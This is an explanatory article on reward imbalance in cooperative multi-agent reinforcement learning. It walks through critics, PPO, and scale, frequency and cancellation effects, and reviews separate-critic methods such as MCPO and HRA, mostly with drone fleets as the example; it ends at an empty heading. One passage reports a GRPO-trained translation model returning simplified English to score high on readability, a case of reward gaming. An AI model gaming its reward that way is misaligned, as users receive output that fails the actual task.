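# Reward imbalance in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, and what separate critics do about it

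## How cooperating agents learn from rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and changes its behaviour to collect more reward in future. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn together towards a shared goal, such as inspecting a factory or searching a disaster site. They often receive more than one reward, for example one for finishing the job and another for staying out of each other's way. Reward imbalance occurs when one of these rewards largely determines what the agents learn and the others have little effect.

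One proposed remedy for reward imbalance gives each reward its own critic, a neural network that predicts how much of that reward is still to come. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Coordination* (Alon and Zhou, 2020) introduces such a method for drones, called Multi-Critic Policy Optimization (MCPO). Other researchers rescale the rewards, use separate policies, correct the gradients, or keep a single team reward. All of these methods modify the same basic learning procedure.

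### A fleet of drones

Alon and Zhou tested their method on a task in which several quadcopters start at new positions in a physics simulator, and each must reach a target without hitting another. A collision ends the attempt. The task is still a standard one. *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026), a drone simulator, includes a benchmark in which twelve drones start on a circle and each must fly to the opposite point, so their direct routes all cross in the middle.

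The state is the full description of the situation at one moment, including where every drone and target is and how fast everything is moving. A single drone usually has access to only part of the state, which is called its observation. *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Su and Aouf, 2026) describes a system that gives each drone 33 numbers, including the displacement to its goal, its velocity, laser range readings in eight directions and its own previous action. The network receives a short run of recent observations, because a single one can leave out a good deal. An action is what the drone does next. In Alon and Zhou's simulator, an action is either four rotor thrusts or a simpler three-number direction of travel. One round of observing, acting and receiving a reward is a time step, and a whole attempt is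 an episode.

A drone that grabs the best reward at each step may fly straight into a crossing it cannot get out of. What it should maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 for arriving a hundred steps from now adds about 3.7 to the current return, so the drone gets a higher return by arriving sooner.

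The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network called the actor. Alon and Zhou's actor outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, from which the drone draws its action. This randomness makes the drone try different actions, so it can find out whether others bring more reward.

### The policy gradient and the critic

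Training adjusts the actor's parameters so that the expected return J goes up. The policy gradient is the direction of that adjustment:

∇J = E[∇ log π(a|s) A(s,a)]

The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in parameters that would make action a more likely in state s. The advantage A(s,a) is a single number measuring how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual performance from that state. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines the strength of the update. E is an average over the states and actions that the current policy produces, taken in practice over a batch of recorded flights.

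REINFORCE, the oldest method of this family, weights each action by the return that followed it. Its gradient estimates are right on average, but they are very noisy because the return from one flight depends on everything that happened after the action, including luck. Amato (2024) explains in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that subtracting a baseline from the return reduces the noise without changing the average gradient, provided the baseline does not depend on the action. The probabilities of all actions in a state always sum to one, so the average of ∇ log π(a|s) over the policy's own actions is zero. Multiplying it by a baseline that is the same for every action still gives zero.

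The usual baseline is V(s), the critic's estimate of the return to expect from state s. With a critic in place, training need not wait for the end of the flight. After a single step it can approximate the advantage as

A(s,a) ≈ r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward just received and s′ the state the drone has moved into. The first two terms are a fresh estimate of the return, made of one real reward and a discounted forecast of the rest. The last term is the forecast from before the action. Suppose the critic predicted 5, the drone paid 0.1 for the energy it used, and the critic now predicts 5.6. With γ = 0.99 the advantage is −0.1 + 5.544 − 5, or about 0.44, and the update makes the manoeuvre more likely. Had the drone swung into another's path and the forecast dropped to 4, the advantage would have been −1.14.

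The critic learns at the same time as the actor, by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the returns that follow. It never chooses an action and can be discarded after training. Its errors still affect what the actor learns, because rewards influence the actor only through the advantage, which is inaccurate when the critic's prediction is.

Alon and Zhou, like many others, update the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method from 2017. The recorded flights come from the old policy, so they become a poor guide once the new policy has moved far from it. PPO therefore takes the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), where "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, there is no further gain once a good action is 1.2 times as likely as before or a bad action is 0.8 times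 as likely. If the policy has moved the wrong way, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the update can still undo the mistake.

### Several learners at once

The simplest way to train a fleet is to give each drone its own actor and critic and let it treat the other drones as part of its environment. However, the other drones are learning too. Suppose one drone finds that it can cut through the middle of the circle because its neighbour always waits. The neighbour then learns not to wait, and the same manoeuvre in the same place ends in a crash. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) states formally that, given one agent's state and action, the probability of the next state depends on the policies of all the others, which keep changing. The environment is therefore non-stationary from each agent's perspective, and the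 agent's old experience becomes outdated.

Agents can fail to coordinate even after their behavior has stopped changing. Two drones meeting head-on are equally safe whether both swerve to their own right or both swerve to their own left. A drone that knows only the value of its own actions has no reason to prefer either side, and if the two choose differently, they collide. Amato makes the general point that each agent's estimates can be perfectly accurate and the joint action still bad, because the estimates don't include which of several good joint plans the other agents are following.

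A shared reward also doesn't indicate which agents earned it, and working that out is called the credit assignment problem. Suppose the fleet receives one team reward, and in one episode three drones arrive while a fourth wanders. If the result is higher than the critic predicted, the update makes the recent actions of all four drones more likely, including those of the one that wandered. These errors tend to average out over enough episodes, but the noise in each drone's gradient grows with the size of the fleet.

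The most common response is centralised training with decentralised execution. Training usually happens in a simulator, where the learning algorithm has access to all positions, observations and actions. In flight, each drone has only its own sensors. The critic is needed only during training, so it can use all the information in the simulator, while the actor uses only what its drone will have in flight.

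Lowe and colleagues built an early and influential version, multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG). Each agent i has an actor that maps its own observation oᵢ to an action, and a critic Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N) that estimates agent i's return from all N agents' actions and x, which in the simplest case is everyone's observations. (A critic written Q scores a state and an action together, while V scores the state alone.) The actor then shifts its action in the direction that raises Qᵢ. Their main motivation was that each agent's environment seems to change as the other agents learn. Once the critic has every agent's action as input, what happens next no longer depends on how the others chose theirs, so the environment stays the same even while the policies change. They trained a separate critic for each agent so that agents could have different rewards, including opposed ones.

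MADDPG is now mostly of historical interest. Amato reports that newer methods often outperform it, including MAPPO, which combines PPO with a centralised critic, but that the use of centralised critics has spread widely. Su and Aouf use one in 2026, giving it the observations of all drones joined end to end. However, Amato also reports that centralised and decentralised critics are equivalent in theory under mild assumptions and often perform about the same in practice.

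In MCPO, Alon and Zhou instead use one actor network for the whole fleet. They join the drones' states into one long vector, feed it to the actor, and split the output into one piece per drone. For ten drones with four rotor thrusts each, the actor has forty outputs. Because it computes all the actions from all the states, it can in principle learn to have one drone wait while another passes, with no messages between them. This differs from parameter sharing, where every drone runs its own copy of the same network on its own observation and two drones in the same situation behave alike.

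In Amato's classification this is centralised execution. There is only one learner, so its environment does not change because other agents are learning, and one network can settle on a single convention for swerving. Credit assignment is still a problem, because training must still identify which of the actor's forty outputs contributed to the reward. The controller must also have every drone's state at every step of the flight, which requires fast and reliable communication. The number of possible joint actions grows rapidly with the number of drones. With five choices per drone, ten drones have almost ten million combinations. A network with continuous outputs does not have to list them, but it must still learn which ones work.

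### Where several rewards come from

So far, each drone or the whole fleet has received a single number as its reward. Real systems usually start with more than one, and they come from different sources.

At every step, Alon and Zhou's simulator returns a list of rewards, one for each drone, reflecting how that drone is doing. MADDPG also uses a separate reward for each agent.

Other systems combine a team reward with individual ones. Su and Aouf reward each drone for progress towards its goal, for visiting new places and for arriving, and penalise it for flying in loops, passing too close to obstacles and colliding. They add a team reward, which includes a bonus tied to the progress of whichever drone is furthest behind, so that one fast drone cannot earn it alone, and a penalty that grows with the gap between arrival times. The formation-flying task in *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* more simply combines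 each drone's reward for holding its position with a penalty for every pair whose spacing is wrong.

An agent with several goals can also have several rewards. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) scores a drone on its closeness to obstacles, its path to the goal and whether its planned route enters a danger zone. In *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors* (2026), where aircraft share a marked route, each aircraft receives rewards for keeping its distance and following the phases of the corridor, a one-time reward for reaching its goal, and a penalty for coming closer to another aircraft than the minimum separation.

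A system can have any combination of these origins. Su and Aouf's individual reward combines several goals, so their system has all three. Learning depends on how many separate rewards the environment produces, called reward sources, and on what the algorithm does with them.

Turning several rewards into one number before learning begins is called scalarisation, and it is usually done by addition. Alon and Zhou write that individual rewards are "usually added and extracted as a scalar", and the more recent systems above fit this description. The deconfliction study takes an equally weighted sum of its three scores. The corridor study adds its rewards and subtracts its penalties. Su and Aouf add the team reward to the individual rewards of all the drones, so their formula credits each drone with the others' progress as well as its own.

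Rewards from different sources are often added together because standard algorithms expect a single reward. Amato defines cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning as the case in which all agents share a single joint reward, so a system with a dozen reward sources meets the definition only after they are summed. MADDPG, by Lowe and colleagues, is an exception, but each of its critics trains only its own agent's actor, so the agents' rewards never compete for the same network. In a scalarised system the rewards do compete, and the critic learns only from their total, which doesn't show how much came from each source.

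## How one reward comes to dominate learning

Alon and Zhou introduced MCPO because they found that policy gradient methods given several rewards "tend to favor lucrative signals while neglecting coordination". In this reward dominance, one source determines most of the policy update. They attribute it to the single critic, which learns only from the total reward, but that is only part of the explanation. Even with a perfect critic, a reward can dominate because of its scale or because it arrives earlier, and the coordination signal can be lost in the noise of other agents' rewards or when gains and losses cancel.

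### Scale

Suppose a fleet of drones receives a target reward of 10 for reaching its destination and a formation reward of 1 for staying in formation on the way. Each reward is 0 if the fleet fails at that task. Early in training, all four combinations of success and failure are equally likely. Many training programs normalise the advantages in each batch by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from the mean. Here the sums of the two rewards have a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of about 5.02.

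| Outcome | Target reward | Formation reward | Sum | Normalised advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses target, breaks formation | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |
| Misses target, holds formation | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Reaches target, breaks formation | 10 | 0 | 10 | +0.9 |
| Reaches target, holds formation | 10 | 1 | 11 | +1.1 |

The target reward moves each advantage up or down by about 1.0 and the formation reward by about 0.1, so the target reward always determines the advantage's sign. When the fleet reaches the target but breaks formation, the advantage is positive, and the update makes all the actions in that flight more likely, including the ones that broke formation. When the fleet holds formation but misses the target, the advantage is negative, and the update makes the actions that held formation less likely.

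How much a reward dominates learning depends on how much it varies between outcomes, not on its size. If the fleet also received 100 in every episode whatever it did, the mean would rise by 100 and no advantage would change. Normalisation doesn't cause the dominance either, because dividing everything by the same number leaves the ratio at ten to one.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method for training language models. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, adds up each answer's rewards and normalises the totals within the group to get each answer's advantage. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is σᵢ/σ, the standard deviation of that reward divided by that of the total. For the drones, this correlation is about 0.995 for the target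 reward and 0.1 for the formation reward. GRPO has no critic, so a critic's errors cannot explain the imbalance there.

They also trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability reward varied more. GRPO raised Llama-3.2-3B's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model returned a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language model acting as judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 36% of the time. Sarashina, a Japanese model, also lost accuracy under GRPO, but the judge preferred its new translations 66% of the time.

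In the drone example, the formation reward still has some influence. Averaged over many episodes, the advantage is 0.2 higher when the fleet holds formation than when it doesn't, but swings of ±1 from the target reward make that difference hard to detect. If the two rewards are independent, the difference takes about 400 episodes to reach twice its standard error. Once the fleet reaches the target every time, the target reward stops varying and only the formation reward is left to learn from. So a difference in scale by itself delays coordination. It does lasting harm if the larger reward contains randomness that training cannot remove, such as the effect of wind gusts, or if the drones have stopped trying alternatives by the time the larger reward's spread shrinks.

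Ichihara and colleagues also tested the effect of persistent noise. A policy had to choose among 50 options, each of which paid three rewards. On average all three rewards favoured the same option, so there was no trade-off between them, but the first had noise with a standard deviation of 10 and the third had noise of only 0.1. Trying each option once and comparing only the third reward would have been enough to find a very good one. When GRPO was trained on the sum of the rewards, it improved the less noisy ones slowly or not at all.

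### Critic error

The critic's squared error gives most weight to the rewards that vary most. Suppose the state halfway through a flight reveals whether the fleet will reach the target and whether it will hold formation. A critic that always predicts the average of 5.5 has a mean squared error of 25.25, of which 25 comes from the target and 0.25 from formation. Learning to predict only the target would remove 99% of the error. Training therefore puts little pressure on the critic to learn about the spacing between drones until its target predictions are very good.

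The critic's remaining error can be larger than the formation reward. An error of 1 is modest for a return that ranges from 0 to 11, but it equals the difference between perfect formation and no formation.

The effect of this error on the actor depends on where it enters the advantage, r + γV(s′) − V(s). An error in the baseline, V(s), adds noise to the actor's updates but does not change them on average. An error in V(s′) does not average out, because the next state depends on the action. Suppose breaking formation takes the fleet to a state where the critic overestimates the target return by 1. With γ = 0.99, the advantage of breaking formation rises by 0.99, which almost exactly offsets the lost formation reward. The actor's updates then barely favor holding formation there until the critic corrects its estimate.

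Direct evidence for this mechanism is limited. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes an agent for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, that predicts the return from each reward separately. Most predictions matched the returns that followed, but the prediction for the landing reward was inaccurate in the last part of the flight. Adding an input to the value function improved that prediction. The experiment shows that errors can be concentrated in one reward, but it didn't test whether critics learn the most variable reward first.

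### Frequency

A drone can receive a reward at every step for getting closer to its target. A team reward for a joint result may come only once per episode, and early in training the fleet may never earn it. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when feedback comes only at the end, a single outcome has to guide many agents' earlier actions. Until the fleet first earns the team reward, that reward is the same in every episode and has no effect on the advantage. Meanwhile, the policy learns from the frequent reward and becomes less random, so the drones try fewer alternatives and are less likely to find the joint behaviour that would earn the team reward.

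*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination* (Khadka, Majumdar and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with simulated rovers that explore points of interest. Each rover received a reward for being close to the nearest point, and the team received a reward at the end for the share of points it had observed. In the harder versions, a point counted only if several rovers were there at the same time.

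Rovers trained only on the team reward learned nothing useful in a simple two-rover version. In the main experiments, Khadka and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards, after normalising both and multiplying the team reward by 10 to make up for its rarity. Performance still fell quickly once a point needed more than three rovers. When a point needed exactly three, the rovers learned to find points but did not form groups, and observed none of them. The researchers tried several other weights for the team reward in one of the algorithms, but none led to progress.

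This is strong evidence that a reward's frequency matters apart from its scale, because the scale had already been corrected. Multiplying a reward by 10 has no effect in episodes where the reward is zero. The same concern arises with a single robot. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) describes a walking robot with an arm. The reward for placing its feet on schedule has a separate critic because that reward arrives less often than the others.

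One reward can also get ahead when both have the same scale and are equally available. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, analysed a very small problem with two situations and two actions, in which each situation has its own correct action, worth a reward of 1. The policy has some parameters for each situation and one that both share. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations, and let g = J(1 − J) for each. Under the policy gradient they change at the rates

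J₁: 2g₁² − g₁g₂

J₂: 2g₂² − g₁g₂

The first term is what the policy learns from its successes in that situation. The second is interference through the shared parameter. Making an action more likely in the first situation also makes it more likely in the second, where it is wrong. If J₁ is 0.5 and J₂ is 0.1, J₁ rises at a rate of about 0.10 while J₂ falls at about 0.006. The policy is already better at the first task, so it produces more successes to learn from and improves faster. The interference fades only when the policy has nearly mastered the first task. By then it rarely succeeds at the second task, so it learns that task very slowly.

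Schaul and colleagues showed that when both probabilities start low, the policy more than half the time begins in a region where only one of them improves. With eight situations, learning went through plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before. The plateaus disappeared when the policy chose its actions at random during training, and far fewer runs had them when the situations shared no parameters. The researchers expect the same pattern in larger systems that learn from their own behaviour with a shared network, although their exact equations cover only the small case.

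MCPO's actor is such a network, since it controls the whole fleet. Alon and Zhou report that even identical copies of a task are learned at different speeds. An early lead for one copy can explain this difference, even though the copies' rewards have the same scale.

### Other agents' rewards

If ten drones have independent rewards that vary equally, and the environment adds them up, no single reward dominates the total. But for any one drone, nine tenths of the variation in the total comes from the other drones' rewards. For N drones, the correlation between a drone's own reward and the total is 1/√N, which is 0.71 for two drones and 0.32 for ten.

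Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) analysed what happens when agents share their rewards equally, in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*. They measured how much knowing an agent's action changes the expected return. If it changes the return very little, or by nearly the same amount for every action and state, the agent cannot work out which actions are worth repeating. As an extreme case, they imagined an environment where only one action in one state earns a reward. If that reward were divided evenly among all states and actions, the average reward would stay the same but the agent would have nothing to learn from. Sharing rewards in a large team has a similar effect, and in their experiments large teams did worse than smaller ones.

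However, an agent sometimes needs to learn from other agents' rewards. Radke and colleagues also describe an environment with two places, where visiting the first earns nothing but makes a reward available at the second. An agent that learns only from its own reward has no immediate reason to visit the first place. If it shares rewards with its teammates, it can be rewarded for going there when a teammate is collecting at the second, and it learns the supporting role. Similarly, when a drone waits so that another can pass, the benefit appears only in the other drone's reward. Removing all the other drones' rewards from the waiting drone's advantage would reduce the noise but also remove its reason to wait.

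### Cancellation

Suppose one drone finds a faster route and gains 5, while another makes an unrelated mistake and loses 5. The total matches the critic's prediction, so the advantage is zero and the actor learns nothing from either event. If such events are independent, they coincide only occasionally and the errors average out. Rewards that regularly move in opposite directions are a bigger problem. For instance, flying faster may increase the progress reward and reduce the safe-spacing reward every time.

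Normalisation can also magnify chance differences in the total reward. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the variance of a sum includes the covariances between its parts, which are negative when rewards move in opposite directions. Suppose two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1. Their sum has a standard deviation of 1.41 if they are uncorrelated, but only 0.2 if their correlation is −0.98. Dividing by 0.2 instead of 1.41 makes the advantages seven times as large, so a chance difference of 0.1 in the total becomes an advantage of 0.5 instead of 0.07.

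Researchers disagree about whether this is harmful. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, call it a failure that amplifies noise. Hu and colleagues consider it a useful way to fit the size of updates to the relationship between rewards, and object only to the influence of scale. In their example, a single large reward accounts for 91% of the variance of the total, so it largely determines the size of every update. Chen and colleagues have the stronger argument when the rewards nearly cancel, because a small difference in the total could then be a real improvement or an accident, and normalisation enlarges both equally.

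### Dominance, priority and conflict

A fleet may reach its target out of formation for reasons other than reward dominance. Its designer may have wanted the target to take priority, or the route may lead through a gap too narrow for the formation, so that no policy could earn both rewards.

In the example with rewards of 10 and 1, the designer might have judged that the target matters ten times as much, or the ratio might be an accident of units. The learning algorithm treats both cases alike, because the weights in a sum determine which outcome is better when goals conflict and also affect how quickly the policy learns each goal.

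If the fleet can reach the target in formation, doing both earns the highest possible total, 11. Doing both would still be best if the rewards were 1 and 1, or 1 and 10, so the weights affect only whether training finds that behaviour. If the fleet never learns to hold formation in this case, the larger reward has dominated learning. If the gap is too narrow to pass through in formation, the fleet must choose between 10 for reaching the target and 1 for holding formation, and giving up formation is what the designer asked for.

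Designers usually set priorities among rewards by weighting them. *Safe Heterogeneous Multi-Agent RL with Communication Regularization for Coordinated Target Acquisition* (2026) gives each robot a weighted sum of four terms, for progress, reaching targets, collisions and varied communication. *LPPG-RL* (2025) instead ranks rewards strictly, so that their priority does not depend on their size. It does this in a task with rewards for staying on the map, avoiding obstacles and reaching goals.

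Correcting the scales of two rewards does not remove a real conflict between them. In *DECOMPOSER*, Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to turn music files into code, with one reward for reproducing the music accurately and another for readable code. They normalised each reward separately so that neither could dominate because of its scale. Giving readability more weight still made the code more readable and the music less accurate, so someone has to choose how to balance the two. Better training on the same rewards can reduce how much of one must be given up for the other, but it may not eliminate the trade-off.

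Two objectives have a gradient conflict if their policy gradients have a negative inner product, which means that a small step that improves one worsens the other. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) presents a method built on this idea, with a separate value function for each part of the reward. But a gradient conflict does not show that the goals are incompatible. The small problem that Schaul and colleagues studied has a gradient conflict throughout training because of its shared parameter, even though one policy can act correctly in both situations.

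Equal rewards are not a reliable sign of success either. Alon and Zhou measure similarity as the cosine of the angle between the average rewards and a list of equal numbers, which gives 1 when the rewards are all equal. This makes sense for their drones, which all have the same task. For the fleet with target and formation rewards, perfect behaviour would earn 10 and 1, and the similarity would be only 0.77.

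### Why coordination usually loses

Coordination requires several agents to do the right thing at the same time. *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (2021) includes a task in which two agents must push a heavy box to a wall. The box moves only if both push in the same direction at the same moment, and they receive a reward only when it reaches the wall.

If each agent, acting at random, does its part 10% of the time, three agents succeed together in one attempt out of a thousand, and seven in one out of ten million. *A Cooperation Graph Approach for Multiagent Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces the term "second-order sparsity" to distinguish this problem from the difficulty a single agent has with rare rewards. The rover results fit this explanation, because performance collapsed when each point needed more rovers, even though navigation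 and perception became no harder.

A rare reward is also noisier relative to its average. Estimating a one-in-ten chance to within 10% takes about 900 attempts, and a one-in-a-thousand chance takes about 100,000. Rarity also worsens the scale problem. If the fleet held formation in only 1% of episodes instead of half, the standard deviation of the formation reward would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and the target reward would count fifty times as much as the formation reward instead of ten.

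These reasons apply when the coordination reward is small and depends on joint success, which is often but not always the case. In *Learning cooperative behaviours in adversarial multi-agent systems* (2023), robots receive small rewards for their movements at each step, gain 500 points if their team wins, and lose 400 if it is defeated. Once the robots begin to win and lose matches, the team result may well be the dominant reward.

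Combining rewards can also make agents worse at both goals. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward*, Sheikh and Bölöni (2020) trained four simulated bodyguards to protect a person in a crowd. The guards earned a team reward for shielding the person and an individual reward for an easier task, keeping a suitable distance. When the researchers combined the rewards in MADDPG, learning swung between the two goals. In three of the four scenarios, the guards did much worse even at keeping their distance than guards trained with separate critics. In a simulated shopping mall, they lost 1.44 points per episode on this task, compared with 0.30 for the guards with separate critics.

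Some designers worry instead that the coordination reward will dominate the target reward. *GAMBIT* (2026), a system that plans routes for groups of robots, omits collision penalties from its reward because they can weaken the signal that leads robots to their goals. A separate procedure prevents collisions while the robots move.

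## The case for a separate critic for each reward

A critic trained only on the total reward does not show which reward caused a change in the total. Suppose two drones each have an expected return of 5. In one step, the first drone clears an obstacle and its expected return rises to 6, while the second drifts towards a wall and its expected return falls to 4. Neither receives a reward during the step. With γ = 0.99, the first drone's advantage is 5.94 − 5 = 0.94, and the second's is 3.96 − 5 = −1.04. A single critic predicts a total of 10 before and after the step, so it gives both drones the same advantage, 9.9 − 10 = −0.1. The update then makes both drones' actions slightly less likely, although only the second drone's action was bad.

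With a critic for each drone, the algorithm has both numbers, so it can encourage the first manoeuvre and discourage the second. The core of Alon and Zhou's argument for MCPO is that training must trace each error back to the reward that produced it, and adding the rewards together destroys the information needed to do so.

Separate critics may also predict returns more accurately. A drone's own return depends mostly on where it is, where its target is and which other drones are nearby. The fleet's total return depends on all of this for every drone. Training corrects each separate critic using the error for its own drone, but it can correct a single critic using only the error in the total, which doesn't show which drone's return caused the error.

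Separate critics can make better predictions whenever the environment reports each reward separately. Matching each advantage to the right actions also requires each reward to belong to a particular agent. For example, a single drone's rewards for reaching its target and avoiding obstacles both depend on the same four rotors, so the algorithm has to combine the two advantages before it can change the thrust.

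### Decomposed critics from 2003 to 2022

The idea is older than deep reinforcement learning. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent out of simpler subagents, each with its own reward and learning process. Every subagent gives a Q-value to each available action, and a central arbitrator picks the action with the highest sum. They preferred this to having subagents recommend actions, because Q-values show how much worse it would be to turn right than left, while a recommendation to turn left does not.

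The arbitrator can choose badly if each subagent values actions as though later decisions will be the best ones for its own reward. Suppose a drone can earn 6 from each of two rewards now, for a total of 12, or fly on to a fork where it can earn 10 from either reward but not both. With Q-learning, each subagent learns the value of acting in the best way for its own reward, so both value the fork at 10. The arbitrator adds these values to get 20, and the drone flies on and earns only 10. With Sarsa, each subagent instead learns the value of the policy that the whole agent actually follows. Since only one of them can collect the 10, their values for the fork add up to 10, and the drone takes the 12. Russell and Zimdars showed that the Sarsa version reaches the best overall policy and that separate Q-learning leads to worse behaviour.

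Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to deep neural networks. Their network, HRA, has shared lower layers and a separate output, or head, for each reward. The agent adds the heads' Q-values and takes the action with the highest total. They argued that the value of a single reward is easier to learn because it usually depends on only a few features of the state.

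In standard HRA, each head predicts returns as if the agent will go on to maximise that head's reward alone, which is the flaw that Russell and Zimdars identified. Van Seijen and colleagues accepted this in return for faster learning. They also tried heads that predict the returns of an agent acting at random. These predictions are all based on the same future behaviour, so their sum is exactly the random agent's total value. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes another solution, RD², in which every head predicts returns as if the next action will be the one with the highest summed value.

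The cleanest evidence for HRA comes from a small game in which an agent collects five fruits on a 10 × 10 grid. The fruits appear at random in five of ten possible places, and each is worth 1. HRA had ten heads, one per place. The comparison method, a deep Q-network (DQN), used the same network but trained it on the total reward. HRA learned much better. Limiting each head's input to the agent's position and the presence of one fruit improved HRA further but made DQN worse. HRA did best when its heads predicted the returns of an agent that acts at random. DQN did worse with that target than with its usual one, so the easier target alone doesn't explain HRA's gain.

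HRA also scored 25,304 points at the video game Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier program. A standard actor-critic method scored 2,423 with similarly processed input, in which each kind of object had its own channel. But the full HRA system had much more built into it than separate rewards. It learned almost 1,800 value functions, mostly for reaching particular places in the maze, and had additional heads for exploration. The score therefore shows what a heavily engineered decomposition can do, but it is weaker evidence than the fruit game about the effect of splitting the value function alone.

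An early version of the Ms. Pac-Man agent also had a reward dominance problem. Its score climbed to about 10,000 and then fell. When only a few pellets remained, the values for avoiding ghosts outweighed the values for eating, so the agent could not finish the level. This got worse as the agent learned more about ghosts. The researchers fixed it by scaling the combined score values to between 0 and 1 and reducing the ghost multiplier from −1,000 to −10. Separate predictions do not prevent dominance if the algorithm adds them without rescaling. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* makes the same point about adding separate advantages. Some designers therefore combine separate critics with normalisation.

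HRA chooses actions directly from its Q-values and has no actor. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) describes how the idea can be applied to PPO. The algorithm calculates an advantage for each reward and a policy gradient from each advantage, then adds the gradients.

In *Multi-Critic Actor Learning*, Mysore et al. (2022) trained one actor to perform a task in several styles, with a separate critic for each style. This improved performance by up to 56% over single-critic methods, and the actor learned some styles that it could fail to learn with a single critic. They also used the method to train characters that switch smoothly between fighting styles in an experimental version of a UFC video game.

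However, those characters follow one chosen style at a time, as *A Method for Fast Autonomy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also points out. Only one critic is relevant to each action, so the actor never has to balance two critics' estimates. The results support the claim that separate critics reduce interference between predictions, but they don't show how to balance several rewards that arrive together, as happens with a fleet of drones.

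### How MCPO works

Alon and Zhou kept the single actor that receives every drone's state and outputs every drone's action. They changed how the rewards reach it.

After each step, the simulator returns a reward vector (r¹, r², …, rⁿ), with one entry per drone. Each entry goes to its own critic. Critic i receives the full state of the fleet, because another drone crossing its path can lower drone i's return, but it learns to predict only drone i's rewards. Training minimises the squared error

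E[(Gⁱ − Vⁱ(s))²]

where Gⁱ is the discounted return that drone i went on to collect. The critics do not have to be identical. If one drone's return is harder to predict, its critic can be larger or deeper than the others.

Each critic then produces an advantage for its own drone:

Aⁱ = rⁱ + γVⁱ(s′) − Vⁱ(s)

This is the ordinary one-step advantage with one drone's reward and one drone's predictions in place of the fleet's.

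With two drones there are now two advantages, but the actor has eight outputs because each drone has four rotors. MCPO repeats each drone's advantage once for each of that drone's outputs. In the example with the obstacle and the wall, the resulting list is 0.94 four times, then −1.04 four times. Alon and Zhou call this list the stacked advantage. For ten drones it has forty entries, and with a single critic all forty would be the same.

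The list has to line up with PPO's probability ratios, so MCPO needs a separate ratio ρₖ for each output k. This is straightforward if the actor draws the outputs independently, since each then has its own probability. Training maximises the average of

min(ρₖAₖ, clip(ρₖ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₖ)

over the outputs and recorded steps, where Aₖ is the advantage of the drone to which output k belongs.

Ordinary PPO has one ratio for the whole joint action, so a big change in one drone's behaviour can stop the update for the entire fleet. MCPO clips each output's ratio separately. Some of the difference between MCPO and ordinary PPO could therefore come from the clipping rather than the critics.

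The effect of the stacked advantage is easiest to see at the start of an update, when all the ratios are 1. Ignoring constant factors, MCPO's policy gradient is then

E[Σᵢ Aⁱ ∇ log π(aᵢ|s)]

where aᵢ is drone i's action. A single critic with accurate predictions would give

E[(Σⱼ Aʲ) Σᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢ|s)]

Multiplying out the second expression gives all the terms in the first, plus terms that pair one drone's advantage with another drone's action. If a drone's action has no effect on another drone's return, the corresponding term only adds noise, and removing it speeds up learning. But MCPO also removes the terms that would reward a drone for waiting so that another can pass.

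The loss may matter little in Alon and Zhou's task. A collision ends the episode for every drone, so as long as a drone can expect more reward from flying on, its own critic already accounts for the reward lost in a crash. The drone can then increase its own reward by avoiding the others. A task in which one drone must give up some of its reward for the others would be a harder test.

MCPO also leaves the actor in one piece, so separate critics cannot prevent interference between drones through the actor's shared parameters.

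### One critic with several outputs

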